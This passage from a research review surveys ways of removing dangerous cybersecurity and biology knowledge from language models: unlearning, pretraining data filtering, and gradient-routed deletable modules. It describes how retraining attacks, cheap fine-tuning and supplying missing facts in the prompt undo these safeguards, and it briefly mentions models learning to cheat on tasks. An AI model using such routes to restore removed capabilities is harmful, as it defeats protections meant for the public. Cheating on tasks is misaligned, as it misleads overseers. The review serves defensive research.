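| Then SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

SimNPO directly penalises the model for giving harmful answers a high probability. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the harmful words. Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the useful ones, and it left hardly any helpfulness in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B. RMU did best on Llama, with half the separation of the model that had never trained on the harmful data.

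RMU's separation rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.37 at 7 billion and 0.53 at 32 billion. This is the most encouraging result in the study, though Kale and Harris did not train a harmless-only model at 32 billion parameters for comparison.

How well a concept separated depended more on the model than on the method. "Automation" was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. So a developer can't assume that a topic that separated cleanly in one model will do so in another.

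Kale and Harris also trained Llama on the harmless answers together with short refusals of the harmful questions. The resulting model reached a separation of 0.43, higher than any unlearning method. Refusal training had an advantage in this comparison because it included extra examples of the right kind of refusal. Still, a developer who only cares about how the model behaves in ordinary use may get more from suppressing a skill than from trying to remove it.

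ConceptGuard has no relearning test, so a high separation score doesn't mean the harmful skill is gone. It covers moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation, but not subjects like bioterrorism. The harmful and harmless answers also come from different models, so an unlearning method might partly be separating two writing styles. Finally, the models learned the harmful answers just before they were trained to forget them, rather than building up the skill throughout their original training.

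### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

One way to protect harmless uses is to find the directions in the model's activations that they rely on and prevent any change along those directions. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, does this with the harmless questions from ConceptGuard.

The method runs those questions through the model and records the activations h that enter a layer. It then finds a small set of directions that captures most of their variation, usually 95%, and puts them in a matrix V. From this it computes

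P = I − VVᵀ

where I leaves a vector unchanged and P deletes any part of it that lies along the protected directions. If unlearning would normally add a change ΔW to the layer's weights W, the method adds ΔW·P instead. For activations that lie entirely along the protected directions, P·h = 0, so the output of the layer stays exactly the same. The guarantee is weaker for real questions, because a little of their activation falls outside those directions.

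In the layers that Ronchetti changed, harmless security work took up only 8% of the directions on average, which left plenty for unlearning.

The main version of the method uses gradient ascent on cybersecurity text, restricted in this way. On Qwen3.5-4B, the share of harmful questions that the model answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered every harmless one. But Ronchetti counted only whether the model answered or refused, so these results don't show whether the harmless answers were as good as before.

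The WMDP cybersecurity score on the same model fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. Results on the other models support this. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused anything before or after the treatment. Wherever dangerous knowledge fell substantially, general knowledge fell too. Granite-4.2-3B's cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, and its MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%.

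Ronchetti reports that the treated Qwen model resisted relearning because its WMDP score did not climb back during 100 steps of retraining. This is very weak evidence, since the treatment had lowered the score by just over one point (about two dozen of 1,987 questions), leaving almost nothing to recover. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin. The relearning test covered only this model, the study does not directly compare the method with RMU, and its largest model has 4 billion parameters.

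### Gradient Sealing

Another approach accepts that somebody will retrain the model and tries to make the retraining ineffective. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, a different team from the makers of WMDP, begin by explaining why low scores offer so little protection. Let S be a model's score on the forbidden subject and θ its weights. If someone takes one small training step of size η, the score changes by about

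ΔS ≈ −η ⟨∇S(θ), g⟩

Here ∇S(θ) is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the score fastest, and g is the gradient of the training loss. The training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to g. The angle brackets measure how closely ∇S(θ) and g line up. The current value of S doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so two models can both score no better than guessing while one learns the subject far faster.

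Ordinary unlearning pushes S down and leaves g free. Gradient Sealing tries to shrink the part of g that matters, in three stages:

1. Train a throwaway copy of the model briefly on the forget set, and see which of its internal gates become more active. A gate is a unit that controls how much of a signal passes through a layer.
2. Select the gates that responded most, since later retraining will probably use them too.
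3. Go back to the original model and train it to keep the inputs to those gates strongly negative. The gate's response is almost flat there, so very little of the training signal gets through.

The third stage adds a penalty of (u − τ)² to the loss whenever a gate's input u is above a negative threshold τ. The loss also keeps the usual forget and retain terms.

In the WMDP test, Zephyr-7B was retrained on documents the defender had not seen. After 125 updates, the sealed model scored 34.1% in biology and 30.2% in cybersecurity. RMU scored 34.8% and 32.5%, and the untreated model 65.4% and 43.8%. Sealing kept both scores lowest, but only slightly below RMU's, and RMU did slightly better in biology when averaged over the earlier part of the run.

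RMU's strong result here is surprising, because its cybersecurity score recovered under retraining in 2024. The two tests used different text, and the 2024 training continued until the model stopped improving, while this run ended after 150 small updates. Since nearly every method withstood this shorter test, it is weak evidence about which of them removed anything.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning new facts about invented authors, and the results depended heavily on the model and the data. They measured how readily each model reproduced the facts after five rounds of training. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest Qwen model in the study, the sealed version reached 92.9% and the undefended one 90.9%, so sealing did not help. The figure was 45.1% when the defender had sealed the model against the same facts that the attacker later used, but a real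 defender would not know the attacker's data in advance.

On a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, the sealed version's score rose by 2.0 percentage points over ten rounds of retraining, compared with 0.8 for the strongest rival method. The sealed version still finished slightly lower because it had started lower. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that this does not show slower learning, which is what a relearning test is meant to detect. The retraining also partly reopened the gates, as the share of gate inputs in the flat region fell from 3.3% to 0.6%.

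Their study covers ordinary retraining, and they do not claim that sealing would stop someone with unlimited computing power. Their only test on hacking knowledge used a model that answered just 44% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions before any treatment. No one knows how sealing would affect a model that can find flaws in Firefox.

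## Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering keeps the unwanted material out of the training text, so the model has nothing to unlearn. But that material is hard to recognise among hundreds of millions of documents, and the finished model may still be able to learn it later.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for dangerous biology in enough detail to show the usual steps.

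1. Define the topic. They started from the research papers in the WMDP forget set for biology. A language model picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. Check every document cheaply. A simple text search looks for the terms, and a document with fewer than two of them stays in. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
3. Send the rest to a stronger classifier. This was a small language model that the researchers had trained to tell dangerous biology from general biology. It reads a document in pieces and flags the whole document if any piece has more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.
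4. Drop what the classifier flags, and make up the lost volume with other text.
5. Train the model from scratch on what remains.

The most thorough version of this pipeline added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The blocklist was crude, with terms as broad as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". On a test set that contained web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier is meant to keep some of those harmless documents in the training data.

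### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with the last 50 billion in a separate phase that had more scientific text. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the last one. The weak filter was the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

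They also had to fix flaws in the test. On the WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. The researchers therefore used two subsets. One leaves out those 405 questions. In the other, called cloze, the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both subsets.

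| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Filtering lowered the cloze score to chance and barely affected general ability. The multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above chance, either because the models had still learned some of the material or because they had found other ways to eliminate wrong answers. There was also little knowledge for filtering to prevent, because the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered about half of the original WMDP biology questions correctly.

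### Filtering single tokens

When only one paragraph of a document is a problem, filtering by document means either losing the rest of the text or keeping that paragraph. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used for their experiments on medicine, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier labelled 18% of documents medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

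They therefore filtered individual tokens, in two ways. Loss masking keeps sentences intact but does not train the model to predict the medical words in them. The model can still learn something about those words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this by replacing each medical word with a placeholder, but that leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impractical, and a word list would not work well because words like "virus" are used in both medicine and computer security. Rathi and Radford instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features that each tend to respond to one theme. They kept 600 features that another model had described as medical. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second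 rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Labelling all the training text this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token.

Token filtering worked much better than document filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. The model trained with document filtering matched an ordinary model trained with about 30 times less. Models of both kinds scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine among those meant to be kept, but not in other subjects.

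Filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a dangerous subject to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

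### What slips through

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the subject that worries developers most, and trained medium-sized models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. However, the drop was only three points, from a score that was already close to chance, and they did not test the effect of retraining.

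Its most useful result may be that adding a second classifier failed to help. The researchers sent the documents that their small classifier flagged to a second one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done best in tests. Scores on the weapons questions then rose slightly instead of falling. The researchers had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real web documents were too different. A developer can't assume that a classifier with excellent test scores will filter real web documents well.

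When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. If the filter missed even a little of the Spanish text, the model became much better at Spanish.

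A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by flagging more text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work as a filter if it removes anything remotely suspicious, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But the more aggressive filters also made their models somewhat worse at everything.

It is unclear whether this problem gets better or worse as models grow. So far, filtering has had a bigger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it up to 5 billion. The same pattern appears outside language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict protein sequences,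 some of them on data without any viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. Because filtered models still improve with size, a large one may perform better on the filtered subject than a small unfiltered one.

The trend could also reverse. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives some idea of how little a model needs. It studied filters for text quality rather than safety, and found that models of 330 million parameters or more could benefit from documents whose words had been shuffled into random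 order. Frontier models are far larger than any model in these experiments.

Filtering also produces only one version of a model per training run, so a developer who wants one with virology for hospitals and another without it for everyone else has to train twice. Few could justify that expense for a frontier model. Correcting a mistake partway through training doesn't help much. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. To get two versions more cheaply, they suggest training the filtered model first and then teaching a copy of it the missing material for trusted users.

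### Retraining a filtered model

That suggestion works only because a filtered model can still learn, and an attacker can exploit that ability too. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text.

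Figures from other studies vary widely. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and it needed 85 million tokens of retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model. When they also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it needed 92 million, so removing three more subjects added only 7 million tokens. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that a model of about a billion parameters trained without medical documents caught up after only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel.

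The comparison each study made probably explains much of the difference. The unfiltered model in the Wikipedia study was trained on many articles of the kind used in the test, so the filtered model had a lot to learn to match it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned medicine from web pages but was tested on research papers, so a filtered model may be able to close the gap largely by adapting to how such papers are written. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods within one study than for estimating what an attacker would need.

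Retraining costs little in all of these cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about $50 in rented computing time. Restoring the largest of their own protein models cost at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could probably manage several thousand.

They think that finding suitable text may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect because it takes expertise to find and judge. This argument is much weaker for hacking, because descriptions of real vulnerabilities, often with working exploits, are public, and security professionals have already sorted and indexed them.

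### Handing the model the missing information

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

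Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped because it also interfered with the model's use of the abstract. But none of the models withstood retraining and the abstract together.

This matters more now that models routinely search the web. Filtering protects best when the missing facts are hard to find, which may be true of some dangerous biology. It protects less when a model is looking for software flaws, because that task begins with the source code. In the example of the 64-byte name, the program the model is asked to read contains all the details of the flaw. If the training data left out buffer overflows, the model can look them up.

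### What a filter for finding flaws would have to delete

To filter out skill at finding vulnerabilities, a developer would have to decide what to do with at least four kinds of text.

Exploits and detailed accounts of attacks are the easiest material to filter out, because they use distinctive language and a blocklist would find most of them. Deleting them might well make a model worse at the late stages of an exploit, which it would learn little about from ordinary programming.

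Bug reports and patches are harder to filter out. The patch for the 64-byte flaw might change a single character, and its note might read only "fix length check", so nothing marks it as security text. A filter that removed every such correction would delete much of the text a model learns debugging from.

Programmers use security documentation to learn which functions are unsafe and how to check input, but attackers can use the same pages to learn what to look for. Leaving it out of the training data risks the less secure code that Barez and colleagues warn about.

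Finally there is ordinary code, which teaches a model how programs behave. No developer of a coding assistant could remove it.

Deleting the first group and perhaps part of the second would leave most of the skill's sources in place, and might not even remove the most important lessons. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* argues that public text seldom contains the whole search for a flaw, such as the 15 failed attempts before the one that worked. If so, models must learn much of their persistence elsewhere, and filtering out security text would not remove it. Rathi and Radford point to a more general problem. Their classifier finds text about a subject, but a developer wants to remove the text that improves the skill, which can be different.

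Most of the experiments above don't address the question because their subjects consist largely of facts. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP hacking texts as examples of what their biology classifier should keep. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with toxic language, where other researchers' filters have given much less durable protection. The ability to find flaws differs from toxic language, but it also doesn't come from a small part of the data.

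Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and research papers, leaving about 40 million tokens of cybersecurity papers out of the training data for some of them. They then measured how well each model predicted papers of that kind. This can show whether a model has missed the field's vocabulary and ideas, but not whether it could find a flaw in a program. Ordinary code also stayed in the training data throughout, and models of this size could hardly find flaws in real software anyway. A proper test would need a model good enough at programming to find flaws, trained from scratch twice, once with security text and once without.

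### Which safeguards survive publication of the weights

Despite these weaknesses, filtering matters a great deal for open-weight models, because the developer's monitoring and safety classifiers are not part of the weights. The effects of refusal training, unlearning and circuit breaking are, but they are easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods failed within a few hundred steps of retraining on dangerous text. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when they retrained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A company adapting such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore disable the safeguard by accident. The Wikipedia retraining did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

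Developers of open biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Since Maiwald and colleagues could undo a similar filter so cheaply, filtering probably does more to stop casual misuse than to stop a skilled group with access to viral sequences, which are widely available.

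Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering last longer by also training the model to predict some of the removed medical documents less well. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on this text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone and nine times as many as after token filtering. General ability hardly changed. On medical exam questions, however, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer retraining run.

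## Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Data filtering gives a developer only one version of a model per training run, and any dangerous text the filter misses can affect weights throughout the network. Gradient routing is meant to avoid both problems. The developer leaves the dangerous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it, then deletes those weights or keeps them for users who need the knowledge.

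### How gradient routing works

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text and then adjusting its weights. The loss, L, is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For every weight, the training software calculates how quickly L would rise if that weight increased slightly. The gradient is the full list of these numbers. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

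w ← w − η·g

Here w is one weight, g is its entry in the gradient, and η sets the step size. Every text can change almost every weight, so what the model learns about viruses is spread across the network.

Gradient routing adds a mask to this rule:

w ← w − η·m(x)·g

The mask m(x) depends on both the weight and the text x. If the mask is 1, the text updates the weight as usual, and if it is 0, the weight doesn't change. Suppose the model trains on a page about viruses with a learning rate η of 0.1. A general-purpose weight is at 0.50 with a gradient of 0.3, and a weight in the part reserved for virology is at 0.20 with a gradient of −0.2. Ordinary training would move them to 0.47 and 0.22. With a mask of 0 on the general weight and 1 on the virology weight, the general weight stays at 0.50 and the virology weight still moves to 0.22, even though the model used both to predict the page.

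*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in a slightly different form, masking the signals that pass backward between layers during training. In one test, the researchers let a model learn from the word "California" through only one of the many numbers that its middle layers pass forward. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had masked nothing for those words.

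"Gradient Routing" describes an effect called absorption, in which knowledge from related text that nobody labelled also collects in the part of the network chosen to hold a topic. The paper suggests that training on the labelled text builds features for the topic in that part, and that these features also help the model predict the unlabelled text. That leaves less error to correct, so training puts less of the topic into the other weights. If this is right, a developer can confine a subject without finding every document about it.

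In early experiments on a small model trained on children's stories, gradient routing removed a topic better than filtering did when some of the stories on that topic were unlabeled. But it also made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labeled and the researchers adjusted for this general damage, retraining undid the removal about as easily as it undid RMU, the unlearning method described earlier.

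Cloud and colleagues also tried virology, in a model of 700 million parameters. They confined the learning from 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of neurons. Deleting the neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of biology papers, so they repaired it with a little general training. After they also retrained it on two biology papers, its loss was 0.182 above the original level on biology papers and 0.032 above it on web text, a modest difference. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method hurt performance a lot in the story test, and wrote that masking the weights directly worked much better.

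### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues published a method of this kind, Selective Gradient Masking, in December 2025. It reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic and sorts the training text into three groups:

- On text labelled as belonging to the topic, the whole network makes the prediction but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is confidently labelled as something else, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
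- On all other text, training proceeds normally and every weight can learn.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers first tested the method on the English and Spanish stories from the previous section, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. This means less than 1% of what the unlabelled text could have taught leaked into the general weights, whereas filtering would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

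The model's English was somewhat worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80% of its training.

The second test used Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and compared the masked model with the filtered models from the previous section. Here the labelling errors arose naturally, because an automatic classifier had assigned each article a single topic and many articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than the filtered models. The masked model would have needed 5% or 6% more computation to match an ordinary model's general knowledge.

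Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology. The masked model needed 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered model, while an RMU-treated model needed 50 and a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325. The masked model therefore passed the relearning test at this scale, and its knowledge of biology counts as removed rather than just suppressed. The 25 extra steps it needed compared with the filtered model probably mean little, because the masked model was slightly worse at everything. When compared with a filtered model of similar general ability, it converged with that model in the later stages of retraining.

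### Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules

Selective Gradient Masking separates one topic from the rest. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026, handles several topics at once. It adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use topic. With four topics, the output of the enlarged part of a layer is

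E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h)

where h is the input, E₀ is the general-purpose core, and E₁ to E₄ are the modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, its general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, but in the main experiment the general weights were frozen and learned nothing about half the time. Anthropic also describes a simpler version in which the general weights are always frozen on dual-use text.

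During training on general text, the software sometimes switches on a module at random so that the core learns to work with and without the modules. When the researchers trained a small model without this step, its general performance dropped whenever a module was on. When they switched on a module for every batch of general text, performance dropped once all the modules were removed.

After training, a developer can delete a module before publishing the weights, or switch it off for some users of a hosted model. A jailbreak cannot bring back a module that is not running, which is an important advantage over refusal training. The developer can also turn a module partly on. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's contribution from zero to full strength, the model's knowledge of that module's topic returned smoothly and its general performance stayed the same.

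### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure how well a model knows a topic with the compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each topic as training proceeds. For any other model, they find the point at which the ordinary model had the same loss, and divide the number of steps up to that point by the length of the full run:

compute ratio = s(ℓ) / s(ℓ_full)

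Here ℓ is the loss of the model under test, ℓ_full is the final loss of the ordinary model, and s gives the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach a given loss.

Suppose the full-data model trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.6 after 10,000 steps and 2.5 at the end. If another model has a loss of 2.6 after its virology module is deleted, it predicts virology papers as well as the full-data model did after 10,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5.

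Loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a model halfway through training has usually learned most of what it will learn. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone. The ratio is useful because it shows how much training the last small improvements required and allows comparisons between topics that differ in difficulty. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for knowledge the model should keep and a low ratio for knowledge it should lose.

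### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment used two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four of the topics, including "Alien Encounters", their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. For comparison, they trained five models from scratch on filtered data. The data for one model excluded all four topics, and the data for each of the others included a different one of the four.

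They also tested two methods that need less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a model whose other weights stay fixed. They trained a model on the general stories only, then trained a separate adapter for each special topic. This is a version of Rathi and Radford's suggestion to teach a filtered model the missing material afterwards. The other method, MaxEnt, is a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

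The table gives the average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios for the removed topics again, after the researchers briefly retrained each model on them.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

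GRAM's scores were very close to filtering's in every column, and it took one training run instead of five. LoRA had the lowest scores on the removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories. The MaxEnt model recovered the topics almost completely when retrained, so MaxEnt had only suppressed them.

The filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, presumably because children's stories are so alike. That left little room for any method to show a large effect, but the difference was still visible in what the models wrote. Given the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound outside, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots in the fields with it off.

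The story model also shows why the researchers did not always freeze the general weights. When those weights never learned from the special topics, the model scored 0.88 on topics it was supposed to keep and 0.78 on removed topics after retraining. When they always learned from them, the scores rose to 1.04 and 0.97. A developer who wants to confine the knowledge well has to accept a somewhat weaker model, even for users who are allowed to have that knowledge.

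### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues used the 800-million-parameter models from the previous section. The training data contained 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four special topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The specialist code was in Lisp, a language rare enough to stand in for a company's private software. Each module had about 49 million parameters.

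GRAM and LoRA both came close to the filtered models on general text, on the topics they kept and on the topics they removed. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with its module fully on, and LoRA scored about 0.95 with its adapter on. Both methods used as much computation as one ordinary training run, while filtering used five times as much.

The researchers then retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed topic, repeating the same text up to 200 times. GRAM and LoRA resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. Since the filtered models serve as oracles here, the result is good evidence that deleting a module removes what its training text taught. But O'Brien and colleagues used far more than half a million tokens on their filtered biology models, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more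 text could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

LoRA performed well enough that a developer may not need GRAM. It is already a common technique, and it can start from any filtered model. Roland and colleagues found two situations in which GRAM did better than LoRA, but they tested each in only one experiment.

### Sixteen configurations and half the labels

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one GRAM model has 2⁴ = 16 configurations. For example, a laboratory could use the model with the virology and nuclear physics modules on, while a software company used it with only the cybersecurity module on. A developer who relied on filtering would need 16 training runs to offer the same options.

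Confining knowledge to separate modules works only if the modules don't interfere with one another. Roland and colleagues tested a GRAM model with only its virology module on, then with all four modules on. Its virology score stayed about the same, even though the model had never trained with all four on together. With LoRA, switching on all four adapters made the model worse on every kind of text. They did not test combinations of two or three modules, but those should interfere less than all four.

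In the other experiment, the researchers hid the topic labels on half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from any virology in it. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with all its modules active, which made absorption possible. In models of 400 million parameters, the average score on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

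This is GRAM's most useful advantage, because no developer can label a whole training set correctly. However, a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text every time, and hiding half the labels doesn't reproduce that. If a classifier never labels one-line software patches as security text, the module gets no labelled examples of them and may not absorb the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error among the questions to study next.

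### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to a filtered model trained on virology but not on the other three topics. The compute ratio on the removed topics fell as the models grew, both before and after retraining.

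The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combined its updates, and GRAM scored higher than expected on the virology it was meant to keep.

The growing resistance to retraining shows that the same small effort achieves less against a larger model. The result is less impressive because the attacker always got the same half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of the text on each topic in the smallest model's original training data, but only about a five-hundredth of that in the largest model's. An attacker who wants to restore a larger model may just need to collect more text.

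A more important caveat is that the compute ratio compares each model with a full-data model of its own size, and full-data models improve as they grow. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms than the smaller ones. Somebody planning to misuse a model cares about what it can do, and a low compute ratio is a poor measure of that.

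### What the experiments did not test

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Better text prediction usually goes along with better performance on real tasks, but, as with the filtered models, nobody has shown that a model without its cybersecurity module is worse at finding flaws in programs.

These models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, as all chatbots and coding assistants are. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used gradient routing in the later training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they did so to keep the models from learning to cheat on their tasks, not to confine dangerous knowledge.

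Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is "not sure" it ever will. Roland and colleagues warn that building it into a production system would take a lot of work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

A similar method has results on more than text prediction. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Every article used the same shared neurons, plus its own random 100 from a pool of 8,000 others. Switching off an article's 100 neurons mostly removed the facts found only in that article and kept those also found in others, much as if the model had never read the article. Models built this way matched ordinary ones on standard language benchmarks.

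This suggests that a model can have removable parts without losing general ability. But the method is designed to keep whatever many sources have in common, which would make it a poor way to remove the ability to find software flaws. A model can learn that skill from millions of programs and corrections, so most of it would end up in the shared neurons.

GRAM has a related problem, because its cybersecurity module learned from research papers while its core learned from ordinary code. Deleting the module leaves whatever the core learned about software flaws from that code. If the module also learned from bug reports and patches, deleting it could weaken the model's ability to debug, just as filtering them out of the training data could.

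Roland and colleagues ask whether some skills are so entangled that even filtering cannot separate them without too much damage, in which case GRAM would fail too, since it only approximates filtering. Cloud and colleagues are a little more hopeful, arguing that gradient routing could confine a narrower set of abilities than a filter can, and so do less damage for the same amount of removal. But they accept that removing a skill may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

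### Whether a model could work out what is missing

When the GRAM research appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. This is the recombination problem that Barez and colleagues raised about unlearning, and it applies to every method that removes knowledge.

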